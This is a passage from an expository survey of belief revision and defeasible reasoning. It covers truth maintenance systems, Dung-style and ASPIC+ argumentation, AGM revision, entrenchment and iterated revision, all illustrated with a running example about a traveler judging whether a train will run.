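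Clearing the labels first prevents beliefs from being justified only by each other. Suppose Mara has also recorded that if the 9:00 runs, it will reach the coast, and that if it will reach the coast, it runs. She then learns that the clerk was only guessing, so K goes out too. If R and "the 9:00 will reach the coast" both kept their old labels, each would justify the other, and Mara would keep believing both with no other reason to. Doyle therefore required *stability*, meaning that a node is in exactly when one of its justifications is valid, and *groundedness*, meaning that every node that is in has a noncircular argument supporting it. Labeling both statements in or both out would satisfy stability, but only labeling both out satisfies groundedness.

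De Kleer (1986) says in *An Assumption-based TMS* that finding noncircular support for a node can require searching the whole network. Some networks have no stable labeling. For example, a node on its own out-list, like the café default that defeats itself, has to be in exactly when it is out, so a program that tries to label it may never stop.

### From a contradiction back to an assumption

On another morning the neighbor says nothing, and Mara goes to the platform believing C, N and K. She sees that the 9:00 did not run. A simple program would respond to the contradiction by undoing its most recent choice, a method called *chronological backtracking*. Using this method, if Mara had last assumed that the station café is open, she would give that up first, although it has nothing to do with the train. *Dependency-directed backtracking*, which Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman developed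 in the 1970s for analyzing electronic circuits, follows the justifications back from the contradiction and considers giving up only the assumptions that led to it.

De Kleer shows the savings with an artificial puzzle. Each of x, y and z is 0 or 1, and the program must compute three enormous factorials, a = (x + 100,000)!, b = (y + 100,000)! and c = (z + 100,000)!. A solution requires a ≠ b and b ≠ c. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 factorials. Chronological backtracking takes 14, but it still wastes work. When x = 0 and y = 0 make a equal to b, it tries another value of z, which cannot help, and it discards factorials it will need again. Three variables with two values each require only six factorials, and a program that records dependencies can compute each one once. It also stores {x = 0, y = 0} as a *nogood*, a set of assumptions known to conflict, so that it never tries that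 combination again.

Doyle's system works back from the missing train and finds that C and N support R. It picks one of them, say N, as the *culprit*. It cannot relabel N directly, because labels follow from justifications. In de Kleer's simplified account, it instead adds a justification for something on N's out-list, in this case "there is a disruption". The new justification has C on its in-list. N goes out, but the contradiction remains because K still supports R. The system backtracks again and finds K as the only assumption, so it adds a justification for "the clerk is unreliable", and R goes out. Resolving one contradiction often leads to another, and a node may go in and out many times before the labels settle.

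The system also uses the new justification to determine when to restore N. "There is a disruption" rests on C, so if Mara later learns that the railway had issued a new timetable, C goes out, "there is a disruption" goes out with it, and N comes back in.

### Many views at once

De Kleer had been writing programs to find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that each component works and predicts how the circuit will behave. When a measurement conflicts with a prediction, at least one component must be faulty. To choose the next measurement, the program needs to compare several incompatible explanations, but Doyle's system could hold only one at a time. If two assumptions conflicted, it worked with one and drew no conclusions from the other. Returning to an earlier view was also awkward, because the only direct way to change an assumption was to introduce a contradiction,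 which the program could not remove afterwards.

De Kleer's assumption-based system tracks many sets of assumptions at once instead of keeping a single current view. Each set is called an *environment*, and each node has a *label* listing the environments from which it follows. To keep labels short, the system leaves out any environment that contains a smaller one on the same label, since the extra assumptions are unnecessary. It also leaves out any environment that contains a nogood, which is a set of assumptions known to be contradictory.

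At home, the label of R is {{C, N}, {K}}. To tell whether R holds under a set of assumptions, the system checks whether the set includes both C and N, or includes K. If Mara withdraws C, N and K remain, and R still holds because of K. The system does not have to change any labels, and if she decides to trust the timetable again, everything she had concluded from it is still recorded.

The system labels a new conclusion by merging one environment from each premise's label, in every possible combination. In de Kleer's example, with the assumptions numbered 1 to 5, "x + y = 1" has the label {{1, 2}, {2, 3, 4}}, "x = 1" has the label {{1, 3}, {4, 5}}, and {1, 2, 5} is a nogood. The two equations imply y = 0. Merging their environments gives {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. The system deletes {1, 2, 4, 5} because it contains the nogood, and {1, 2, 3, 4} because {1, 2, 3}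 is enough to derive y = 0. The label of "y = 0" is therefore {{1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4, 5}}.

Circular support needs no special check in this design. If a and b have no support except each other, both labels are empty, so neither has an environment to pass to the other. If a gains an environment from elsewhere, the system passes it to b and back to a, which already has it. A longer loop might add assumptions along the way, but the system would delete the resulting environment because it contains one already on a's label.

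When Mara sees that the 9:00 did not run, {C, N} and {K} both become nogoods, and the labels change:

| Statement | Label at home | Label on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| C: the timetable is current | {{C}} | {{C}} |
| N: there is no disruption | {{N}} | {{N}} |
| K: the clerk is reliable | {{K}} | empty |
| R: the 9:00 runs | {{C, N}, {K}} | empty |
| There was a disruption | empty | {{C}} |
| The timetable is out of date | empty | {{N}} |

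Mara can no longer combine C with N, but the system still draws conclusions from each separately. It keeps both explanations of the missing train, the same two that Makinson's method gives, without selecting one.

### What each design costs

McAllester compares de Kleer's design with simple propagation, in which a program starts from one set of assumptions and marks what follows, step by step. Both methods give the same answers. For rules written in a standard form, propagation answers each question in time proportional to the total size of the rules, but de Kleer's design can take exponential time and memory to answer a single question.

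Labels can grow this much in ordinary problems. Suppose Mara is planning a journey in ten stages, and for each stage she can assume that a train will run or that a bus will. The label of "Mara arrives" contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 environments, one for each combination of trains and buses. With twenty stages, it contains more than a million. Simple propagation would start by assuming that everything runs and reach the answer in a few dozen steps.

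De Kleer argues that such growth is seldom a problem in practice. He considers the system usable with a thousand assumptions, which have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, because small nogoods usually rule out most of them at once. He thinks it is hard to make the system consider every combination unless the problem takes exponential effort to set up or has exponentially many solutions. The ten-stage journey does have 1,024 solutions, but Mara needs only one to know whether she will arrive. De Kleer accepts that his design suits tasks that call for all the solutions, and that finding fewer takes extra work. DeCoste (1991) reports that labels tend to grow combinatorially as problems become more complex, and describes a version that can compress a whole label into a single assumption, though this makes answering somewhat slower.

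Exponentially large labels can still be useful for comparing explanations. They give the smallest sets of assumptions behind each prediction, so a fault-diagnosis program can use them to look for the fewest broken components that would explain a measurement. McAllester adds that engineers often assume only one component has failed, and then they do not need the full system.

*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) surveys these programs and the formal theories of belief change that followed. Almeida and Casals credit the early programs with tracking dependencies effectively and having a modular design, but note that most researchers in the field demonstrated their systems only on toy problems. The exceptions they name include DART, an expert system that reasoned similarly to Doyle's program, and GDE, a diagnostic program built on de Kleer's.

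A programmer today might instead use a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Almeida and Casals suggest that recorded dependencies may work better when each belief depends on few others and changes are small and frequent, while SAT solvers may work better when beliefs are densely connected. SAT solvers also benefit from decades of optimization that truth maintenance programs have not had. Researchers have not yet compared the two approaches systematically, so it is unclear how much of the early programs' advantage would remain.

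### Choosing what to drop

The nogood {K} has one member, so Mara must give up K. The nogood {C, N} has two, so she must give up C or N, but her records don't show which. Almeida and Casals point out that a justification records how the reasoner inferred something, not how much it would prefer to keep it. Doyle's system chose which assumption to retract largely by rules of thumb. De Kleer's system left the choice to the problem solver, which had access to all the consistent combinations but needed some other basis for choosing among them.

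Later theorists made this choice a separate part of the method. In *kernel contraction*, a reasoner who wants to give up a statement finds every minimal set of beliefs that implies it, and an *incision function* selects at least one belief to remove from each set. If Mara's firm beliefs stay fixed, the minimal sets for R are {C, N} and {K}, which is the label R had at home. Almeida and Casals suggest that users could supply the preferences that guide the incision function, that a program could learn them, or that beliefs with more or stronger justifications could count as firmer. Counting justifications would not help Mara choose between C and N, because she has one for each.

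She could instead give up as few assumptions as possible, as in the search for the fewest broken components. The result depends on what she has recorded as an assumption. In de Kleer's system, removing a justification directly can mean rebuilding labels throughout the network, so he recommends adding an extra assumption to any justification that the user may want to retract. Suppose Mara adds the assumptions J, that her conditional about the train is correct, and V, that she is watching the right platform. The nogoods are now {C, N, J, V} and {K, V}. Giving up V alone resolves both conflicts. If she keeps V, she must give up K and at least one of C, N and J.

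The rule therefore implies that Mara is on the wrong platform. That is a reasonable suspicion when a timetable and a clerk have both told her the train would run. But the rule treats all assumptions as equally easy to give up. If she is standing under a sign with the right platform number, a disruption and a careless clerk may be more likely than one mistake about where she is.

In *On Universal Theories of Defaults* (1988), Doyle argues that defaults express preferences among sets of conclusions, and that conflicting defaults are inconsistent preferences. For example, accountants are mild-mannered by default, and Hell's Angels are rough-mannered. If Bill is an accountant and Spike is a Hell's Angel, these rules conflict only when someone learns that Spike is Bill's nickname. Such conflicts arise naturally when a database combines the knowledge of several experts. Doyle compares resolving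 them to group decision-making, and because of well-known negative results in that field, he doubts that any single theory of defaults could cover every case. He later wrote that a reasoner may need to keep both rules and resolve such conflicts case by case.

Doyle also thinks that a reasoner should weigh the effort its assumptions involve as well as how likely they are to be true. He gives the example of someone who packs the car for work without first checking that it runs. Let p be the probability that the car works, k the effort of a full check, and s the smaller effort of packing the car and trying to start it. If the car is broken, someone who assumed it worked spends both s and k. Assuming that it works is still the better policy whenever pk > s.

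The same consideration could settle Mara's choice between C and N. If she wrongly keeps C, she may come back tomorrow for a train that no longer runs, whereas if she wrongly keeps N, she only wastes a minute looking for a new timetable. She may therefore do better to doubt the timetable, even if a disruption is somewhat more likely.

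## When one line of reasoning conflicts with another

Doyle's and de Kleer's programs record what supports each belief, but when two assumptions conflict, those records do not show which is better supported. Argumentation theorists treat an objection as an argument in its own right. Its premises and steps may also be mistaken, so a reasoner can question the objection before giving anything up. On this view, a reasoner can keep an assumption if the arguments for it withstand the arguments against it.

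### Defeating a defeater

Mara is at the station and expects the 9:00 train to run because the timetable lists it. A passenger tells her it is not running. The passenger's statement is a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe the opposite of her conclusion. The timetable is also a reason to disbelieve what the passenger says, so each argument rebuts the other.

A porter then mentions that the passenger was reading yesterday's notice. Like the neighbor's remark about the timetable, this is what Pollock calls an undercutting defeater. The railway may have canceled today's train as well, but the passenger's statement is no longer evidence of that. The attack goes in one direction only, because the passenger's statement is not evidence about the date on the notice. Mara can now rely on the timetable again. This is *reinstatement*, in which a belief regains its standing because something has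 defeated its defeater.

Without the porter, Mara would have two equally good arguments for opposite conclusions. Pollock compares this to hearing from one reliable person that it is raining and from another that it is not. He thinks we should believe neither, and calls the situation *collective defeat*. This is a problem for the simple rule that an argument fails exactly when it has an undefeated defeater. If both arguments fail, neither has an undefeated defeater, so by the rule both should succeed. Pollock solves this by considering every way of labeling the arguments "defeated" or "undefeated" that obeys the rule, and accepting only arguments that are undefeated in all of them. Two labelings obey the rule here, each favoring a different speaker, so he accepts neither argument.

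Pollock also argues that rebutting and undercutting defeaters are the only kinds. In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001), he uses probabilities to explain the specificity principle, by which a rule about penguins overrides a rule about birds, as a case of undercutting. If most Fs are G, then learning that something is F is a defeasible reason to believe that it is G. Learning that it is also H undercuts this reason if the probability of being G is different for things that are both F and H. Learning that Tweety is a penguin therefore undercuts the inference from Tweety's being a bird to its being able to fly.

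### Dung's framework

Working out which arguments survive gets harder as more of them interact. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave a general method based on the saying that "the one who has the last word laughs best". The method uses an *argumentation framework*, which is a set of arguments and a relation that specifies which arguments attack which. It does not depend on what the arguments are about.

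A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks any member. It *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument, and it is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is not part of any larger one. The *grounded extension* of a finite framework is the set reached by starting with the empty set and repeatedly replacing the current set with the set of all arguments it defends, until nothing changes.

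Mara's situation contains three arguments:

- a: the timetable lists the 9:00, so it will run.
- b: the passenger says that it is not running, so it will not run.
- c: the porter says that the notice was yesterday's, so the passenger's statement is no evidence.

Here a and b attack each other, and c attacks b. Nothing attacks c, so F(∅) = {c}. Since c attacks b, it defends a, and F({c}) = {a, c}. Applying F again adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {a, c}. It is also the only preferred extension.

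Now suppose a cleaner says that she put the notice up this morning. Call this argument d. It contradicts the porter, so c and d attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, which means F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. There are three preferred extensions:

| Preferred extension | What Mara would believe |
|---|---|
| {a, c} | The notice was yesterday's, and the train will run. |
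| {a, d} | The notice is today's, but the timetable is right and the train will run. |
| {b, d} | The notice is today's, and the train will not run. |

A credulous reasoner may adopt any of the three extensions. A skeptical reasoner accepts none of the four arguments, because none is in every extension. Dung's method does not count how many extensions contain an argument, so it makes no difference that a is in two of the three.

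Dung showed that several earlier systems are special cases of this framework. Reiter's default logic corresponds to *stable extensions*, conflict-free sets that attack every argument outside them. Some frameworks have no stable extension, and Pollock objects that one bad argument can cause this. In his example, Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink, but he becomes unreliable around pink elephants. The argument that the elephant is pink therefore defeats itself. Like the café default, this argument would leave Mara without a stable extension. A preferred extension always exists, and here it leaves out Robert's argument.

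### Building the distinction into arguments

Dung's framework does not distinguish firm beliefs from assumptions, because it ignores what arguments contain. ASPIC+, which grew out of a European research project, adds this information. As Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, explain, the user divides premises into *axioms*, which no argument can attack, and *ordinary premises*, which arguments can attack. The user also divides rules into *strict* rules, written →, whose premises guarantee their conclusion, and *defeasible* rules, written ⇒, whose premises only support it. This allows three kinds of attack:

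| Attack | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | An ordinary premise | "Your timetable is out of date." |
| Rebutting | The conclusion of a defeasible rule | "The 9:00 is not running." |
| Undercutting | The use of a defeasible rule | "The passenger was reading yesterday's notice." |

An objector cannot directly attack the conclusion of a strict rule and has to attack an ordinary premise or an earlier defeasible step instead. An argument made only of axioms and strict rules therefore cannot be attacked, so in this system a reasoner's firm beliefs include everything that strictly follows from its axioms.

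Undermining and rebutting attacks fail if the part of the argument they target is stronger than the attacking argument. Undercutting attacks succeed regardless of strength, so even a weak reason to distrust the passenger defeats the passenger's argument unless something defeats that reason.

*Assumption-based argumentation*, which Bondarenko, Dung, Kowalski and Toni developed in the 1990s, is simpler because it has only strict rules and assumptions. Each assumption has a *contrary*, and one argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of an assumption the other uses. To argue from the passenger's statement, Mara would add the assumption that the passenger is well informed, and the porter's remark would attack that assumption. All uncertainty is then in the premises. The contrary relation need not be mutual. If Mara assumes there is no disruption only because she has no evidence of one,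 evidence of a disruption attacks her assumption, but her assumption does not attack the evidence.

In *Clarifying some misconceptions on the ASPIC+ framework*, Prakken and Modgil describe ASPIC+ as an attempt to unite systems that allow attacks only on premises with systems that allow them only on defeasible inferences. One reason to keep defeasible rules is that, unlike the conditionals in Poole's Theorist, they do not work in reverse. For example, a reasoner cannot use the defeasible rule that men have no beard to conclude that someone with a beard is not a man.

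### The weakest link and the last link

To compare arguments, a reasoner must work out the strength of a whole argument from the strength of its premises and rules. Under the *weakest-link* principle, which Pollock defends, an argument is as strong as its weakest premise or step. An argument with ten equally strong steps is then as strong as an argument with one such step. Pollock also denies that separate arguments for a conclusion add up, so the timetable and a clerk's assurance together would support R ("the 9:00 runs") no more than the stronger of the two alone. In his 2001 theory, however, an objection too weak to defeat a conclusion can still reduce its strength, and several objections can sometimes defeat an argument that none of them could defeat alone.

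Under the *last-link* principle, only the last defeasible rule in each argument counts, or the last few if a strict rule combines several lines of reasoning. Modgil and Prakken give an example in which the two principles disagree. A professor is snoring in a library where three defeasible rules apply:

1. Someone who snores is misbehaving.
2. The library may deny access to someone who misbehaves.
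3. The library may not deny access to a professor.

Suppose rule 2 is the strongest rule and rule 1 the weakest, and we are less certain that the person was snoring than that the person is a professor. The argument for denying access uses rules 1 and 2, and the argument against uses rule 3. Under the last-link principle, we compare rule 2 with rule 3. Rule 2 is stronger, so the library may deny access. Under the weakest-link principle, the argument for denying access is only as strong as rule 1 and the less certain premise that the person was snoring, so the library may not deny access.

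Some theorists prefer the last-link result because the conflict is between two rules about access, and whether snoring counts as misbehavior is a separate question. But the same structure can describe matters of fact. Suppose people born in Scotland are probably Scottish, Scots usually like whisky, and fitness lovers usually do not. If we are unsure whether a fitness lover born in Scotland is Scottish, that doubt should weaken the conclusion that this person likes whisky, as it does under the weakest-link principle. Modgil and Prakken suggest that the last-link principle may suit legal and moral rules, while the weakest-link principle may suit reasoning about facts. Mara might then use the weakest link to decide whether the train will run and the last link to decide whether the railway owes her a refund.

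### A married bachelor

Marking some rules as strict does not guarantee that a reasoner's conclusions respect them. Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, found this problem in an early version of ASPIC. John wears what looks like a wedding ring, and he often stays out late with his friends. The system has four rules:

- wears a ring ⇒ married
- stays out late ⇒ bachelor
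- married → has a wife
- bachelor → does not have a wife

One argument concludes that John has a wife, and another concludes that he does not. They attack each other, so a skeptical reasoner accepts neither. But no argument concludes that John is not married or that he is not a bachelor, so the system accepts both that he is married and that he is a bachelor. The system never accepts a statement together with its negation, so its output looks consistent. However, a user who applies the strict rules to that output will conclude that John both has and does not have a wife.

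Caminada and Amgoud propose that any such system should meet three conditions. *Direct consistency* means that the accepted conclusions never include both a statement and its negation. *Closure* means that they include everything that follows from them by strict rules. *Indirect consistency* means that adding those consequences never produces a contradiction. The early ASPIC met only the first condition. Two other systems avoided the problem with John but failed in larger cases, because they checked for conflicts only between two arguments at a time. For example, suppose Mara firmly believes that only two drivers are at work, and assumes that the 9:00, the 9:10 and the 9:20 will each run with its own driver. Any two of these assumptions can be true together, but with only two drivers at work, all three can't be.

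The repair has two parts. The first is *transposition*, which lets the reasoner use strict rules in reverse. For every strict rule φ₁, …, φₙ → ψ and each condition φᵢ, the system adds a rule that concludes ¬φᵢ from ¬ψ and the other conditions. In John's case, it adds "has a wife → not a bachelor" and "does not have a wife → not married". The ring now supports an argument that John is not a bachelor, and his late nights support an argument that he is not married. The grounded extension therefore contains neither "married" nor "bachelor".

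Some preferred extensions can still contain both. The argument that John is a bachelor can attack the argument that he is not, and the argument that he is married can attack the argument that he is not married, so the pair defends itself. The second part of the repair, which ASPIC+ later kept, allows an argument to rebut only the conclusion of a defeasible rule. "Not a bachelor" comes from a strict rule, so "bachelor" can no longer attack it. There are now two preferred extensions, one in which John is married and one in which he is a bachelor. Caminada and Amgoud proved that if the strict rules are consistent, the two changes together guarantee all three conditions for grounded, preferred and complete extensions. Assumption-based argumentation can have the same problem, and Modgil and Prakken show that transposition removes it there too.

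Mara needs transposition as well. Suppose her conditional is the strict rule C, N → R, where C is "the timetable is current" and N is "there is no disruption". C and N are ordinary premises. After watching the empty track, she adds ¬R as an axiom. ¬R cannot rebut R, because R comes from a strict rule. Without transposition, nothing attacks C or N either. Transposition adds the rules C, ¬R → ¬N and N, ¬R → ¬C. Each assumption then supports an attack on the other, which gives the same two explanations as Makinson's method. If she ranks C above N, only the attack on N succeeds, as with Brewka's layers. Firm beliefs can limit her assumptions only if she can reason back from an impossible consequence to whatever led to it. De Kleer's program did this by recording nogoods.

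A system can also add too many rules. Caminada and Amgoud considered closing the strict rules under all of classical logic, which also guarantees the three conditions but lets a reasoner derive anything from a contradiction. Two arguments about whether Nixon was a pacifist could then combine into an attack on the claim that the 9:00 will run. Transposition adds at most one rule for each condition of each strict rule.

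Some philosophers doubt that reasoners should always accept everything that follows from their assumptions. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, there is an excellent reason to believe that any given ticket will lose. With transposition, the conclusions that the other 999,999 tickets will lose imply that the remaining ticket will win, so every ticket's argument has an attacker. Pollock accepts that we should believe only that each ticket is very likely to lose, not that it will. Prakken, in *Rethinking the Rationality Postulates for Argumentation-Based Inference*, thinks that it can be rational to accept conclusions whose consequences conflict. He proposes a variant of ASPIC+ that keeps direct consistency but only restricted forms of closure and indirect consistency. His view is more plausible for the lottery, where only one of the million conclusions is false, than for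 John, where at least one of the two conclusions must be.

### Which extensions, and whose strengths?

Besides grounded, preferred and stable extensions, Caminada and Amgoud mention complete, semi-stable, ideal and CF2 extensions, and a reasoner's conclusions can depend on which kind is used. Suppose one railway app gives platform 1 for Mara's train, another gives platform 2, and a stranger says platform 3. Mara trusts the apps equally, and more than the stranger, but she trusts the stranger more than her own guess that platform 3 will be empty. The apps' statements attack each other, and both defeat the stranger's statement, which defeats her guess. The grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, one for each app, and both contain her guess, because the stranger is wrong whichever app is right. A skeptical reasoner therefore accepts that platform 3 will be empty when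 using preferred extensions, but not when using the grounded extension.

Defenders can reply that such disagreements are limited. Almost all the proposed methods accept an argument that nothing attacks, and Pollock points out that if no chain of inferences and attacks leads back to its starting point, there is only one way to label the arguments. But such loops are common, since two equally strong arguments for opposite conclusions form one.

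It is harder to say where the strengths come from. Modgil and Prakken leave them to the user, as Brewka does with his layers. A critic could object that this lets the user decide the outcome by choosing the ranking. One reply is that people can check a ranking of witnesses or laws independently of any particular dispute. Pollock tries to derive strengths from probabilities, so that a generalization with fewer exceptions gives a stronger reason, but he later rejected and replaced his 1995 method for combining strengths.

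### Debates between language models

Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, apply several of these ideas in CHAL, a system in which language models debate questions without agreed answers. Each model states its position as numbered items labeled as definitions, assumptions, evidence or claims, and records which items depend on which. Opponents challenge particular items, and the defender can refute a challenge, concede it or defer. A separate model acts as judge. If a challenge succeeds, the defender must weaken its position. There are no axioms, so opponents may challenge even definitions and evidence.

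Every item has a strength between 0 and 1 that cannot exceed that of the weakest item it depends on, as in Pollock's principle. When a model weakens an assumption, the program lowers the strength of any claim that now exceeds this limit. When a model retracts an item, the program sets the item's strength to 0 and ignores it in later calculations. The strength of the whole position is the average strength of its n claims multiplied by n/(n + 1). One claim of strength 0.9 therefore gives 0.45, but two such claims give 0.6, even if the second only restates the first.

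Giovannelli and Kent staged debates on whether free will exists between an empiricist and a believer in the supernatural, using OpenAI's o4-mini for every model. They ran ten debates of five rounds each for each of three kinds of judge. The empiricist did better when the judge scored arguments on logic alone or on logic and duty-based ethics equally, but the believer in the supernatural did better with similar arguments when the judge scored on ethics alone. Which assumptions survived depended largely on the judge's scoring standard.

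## Ordering beliefs by how firmly they are held

A reasoner using ASPIC+ compares the strengths of its assumptions but never questions its axioms. Other theorists rank both on one scale, so a firm belief is just one that is very hard to give up.

In 1994 Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of this kind for default reasoning. They argued that people reason with what they firmly believe and also with *expectations*, such as that a bird will fly. An expectation differs from a firm belief only in being easier to defeat, so both can go in one ordering. Let p < q mean that p is easier to defeat than q, and let p |~ q mean that q is a reasonable conclusion from p. Then:

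p |~ q if and only if q ∈ Cn({p} ∪ {r : ¬p < r})

A reasoner who learns p may rely on everything they expect more firmly than ¬p. Suppose Mara learns that the drivers are on strike. She can no longer rely on N ("there is no disruption"), because she cannot have expected it more firmly than she expected the drivers to be at work. She can still rely on firmer expectations, such as her expectation that the station is where it was yesterday. Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors recall in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Expectations Orderings, and Conceptual Spaces* that this method needs only classical logic and an ordering of expectations.

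### AGM revision

Gärdenfors and Makinson adapted their formula from a theory of how to change one's mind that they had published with Carlos Alchourrón in 1985. The theory is now called AGM, after their initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors had been studying conditional sentences.

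AGM represents a reasoner's beliefs by a *belief set* K, which contains all of its own logical consequences. Nobody actually believes every consequence of their beliefs, but the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as what a person is committed to believing. A belief set can change in three ways:

- *Expansion*, K + p, adds p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows.
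- *Revision*, K * p, adds p and removes enough old beliefs to stay consistent.

The *Levi identity*, K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, defines revision in terms of the other two. When Mara sees that the 9:00 did not run, she first stops believing R ("the 9:00 runs") and then adds ¬R. The main postulates for revision are:

| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The new belief set contains all its consequences. | K * p = Cn(K * p) |
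| Success | The reasoner accepts the new information. | p ∈ K * p |
| Inclusion | Every new belief follows from the old beliefs and p. | K * p ⊆ K + p |
| Vacuity | If p is consistent with the old beliefs, the reasoner just adds it. | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p |
| Consistency | The result is consistent unless p is contradictory. | If p is consistent, so is K * p |
| Extensionality | The wording of p makes no difference. | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K * p = K * q |
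| Superexpansion | Learning p and q together supports nothing beyond revising by p and then adding q. | K * (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K * p) + q |
| Subexpansion | It supports no less, provided q is consistent with the result of revising by p. | If ¬q ∉ K * p, then (K * p) + q ⊆ K * (p ∧ q) |

Some theorists reject Success, the postulate that a reasoner always accepts new information, because it may be better to refuse unbelievable news. Vacuity, which keeps all existing beliefs when new information is consistent with them, handles the neighbor's remark no better than Makinson's default assumptions did. Mara can add the remark to her beliefs and go on trusting her timetable. To stop trusting it, she has to treat the remark as a reason for contraction, that is, for giving up a belief, and the postulates don't help her recognize such reasons.

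The postulates also leave open which beliefs to give up. In Gärdenfors's example in *Belief Revision*, a database contains the statements that all European swans are white, that the bird in the trap is a swan, that it comes from Sweden, and that Sweden is part of Europe. The bird turns out to be black. Logic does not determine which of the four statements to drop. If the user drops the first, they could still believe that all European swans except this one are white, or only that all European swans except some Swedish ones are white.

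Keeping as many beliefs as possible does not work. Suppose Mara contracts K to a maximal subset that does not imply R. Since K contains R, it also contains "R, or it is raining in Lima" and "R, or it is not raining in Lima". Together these imply R, so every maximal subset contains exactly one of them, and when Mara adds ¬R she acquires an opinion about the weather in Lima. If she instead keeps only what all the maximal subsets share, her old beliefs add nothing to ¬R, as with Makinson's default assumptions when K is closed under logical consequence. AGM's solution, *partial meet contraction*, selects the best maximal subsets and keeps what they have in common.

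In *Levels of belief in nonmonotonic reasoning*, a chapter of Huber and Schmidt-Petri's *Degrees of Belief*, Makinson (2009) says that the same collapse "almost forces" theorists of default reasoning to introduce levels of belief. He also thinks that ranking whole sets of statements is backwards, since a set's credibility should depend on the credibility of the statements in it.

### Entrenchment

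Gärdenfors stated five postulates for entrenchment, where p ≤ q means that p is at most as entrenched as q, so that a reasoner would give up p at least as readily:

- **Transitivity:** if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
- **Dominance:** if p implies q, then p ≤ q. A reasoner who gives up q has to give up p as well.
- **Conjunctiveness:** p ≤ p ∧ q or q ≤ p ∧ q. To give up "p and q", it is enough to give up one of them.
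- **Minimality:** if K is consistent, the statements outside K are exactly those at the bottom of the ordering.
- **Maximality:** only logical truths are at the top.

Together, Dominance and Conjunctiveness make a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched conjunct, as in Pollock's weakest-link principle for arguments. Under Maximality, only logical truths are maximally entrenched, so Mara could in principle give up her conditional, (C ∧ N) → R, whereas default logic would treat it as a fixed background fact.

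To revise by p, the reasoner keeps every belief more entrenched than ¬p and adds p:

K * p = Cn({q : ¬p < q} ∪ {p})

Adding p to the beliefs more entrenched than ¬p never produces a contradiction unless p is itself contradictory. If it did, those beliefs would imply ¬p, and so would some finite set of them. The conjunction of that set would be as entrenched as its weakest member, and therefore more entrenched than ¬p. But the conjunction would also imply ¬p, so by Dominance it could not be more entrenched than ¬p.

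Suppose Mara's belief in N is less entrenched than her belief in C ("the timetable is current"), and both are less entrenched than her conditional. R follows from these three beliefs, so it is at least as entrenched as N. Suppose it is no more entrenched than N, since she has no other reason to believe it. When she sees that the train did not run, she gives up every belief at or below R's level, including N, but keeps C and the conditional. Together with ¬R, these imply ¬N, so she concludes that there was a disruption.

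If C and N are equally entrenched, she gives up both. If she held "C or N" more firmly than either one alone, she keeps it and concludes that exactly one of them failed. If she didn't, perhaps because she suspected that engineering works might upset both at once, she concludes only that at least one failed. Makinson's default method always led to the first conclusion, but an ordering lets her choose between the two.

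### Grove's spheres

In 1988 Adam Grove showed that the same theory can be pictured as a set of nested spheres. Each point inside them is a *possible world*, a complete description of how things might be. In Mara's case, a description only needs to cover C, N and R. Suppose from now on that the train runs only if C and N both hold. Together with her conditional, this leaves four possible worlds. The train runs in CN but not in C¬N, ¬CN or ¬C¬N.

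The innermost sphere contains the worlds in which all the reasoner's beliefs are true, which for Mara is just CN. Each larger sphere adds worlds she finds less plausible. Since she trusts the timetable more than her luck with the signals, the second sphere adds C¬N, the third adds ¬CN, and the fourth adds ¬C¬N.

To revise by p, the reasoner finds the smallest sphere that contains a world where p is true, and believes whatever holds in all the p-worlds in that sphere. For ¬R, the smallest such sphere is {CN, C¬N}, and its only world without a train is C¬N. Mara again keeps C and concludes that there was a disruption. Grove proved that revision with spheres and revision with entrenchment always give the same result.

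### The second revision

Huber's *Ranking Theory* describes Sophia, who expects rain on Tuesday and sun on Wednesday, and who thinks that weather forecasts are never wrong. Her belief about Wednesday is the least entrenched of the three. On Monday she comes to believe that the forecast is for rain on both days, so she stops expecting sun on Wednesday. Then Tuesday turns out sunny. Either she misheard the forecast or forecasts are sometimes wrong. She used her original ordering to choose a new belief set on Monday, but AGM did not supply a new ordering for that set, so it does not determine which belief she should now give up.

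In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates for such cases:

- If q implies p, then (K * p) * q = K * q. Someone who hears that Sophia had wine, and then that she had red wine, should end up with the same beliefs as someone told only that she had red wine.
- If q implies ¬p, then (K * p) * q = K * q. Someone who hears that she had no wine, and then that she had red wine, should also end up with those beliefs.
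- If p ∈ K * q, then p ∈ (K * p) * q. If q alone would lead the reasoner to believe p, learning p beforehand should not prevent this.
- If ¬p ∉ K * q, then ¬p ∉ (K * p) * q. If q alone would not lead the reasoner to reject p, learning p beforehand should not make it do so.

A reasoner who learns p should leave the order within the p-worlds and the order within the ¬p-worlds unchanged. The reasoner may move the p-worlds forward relative to the ¬p-worlds, but never backward. The postulates do not determine how far forward the p-worlds move.

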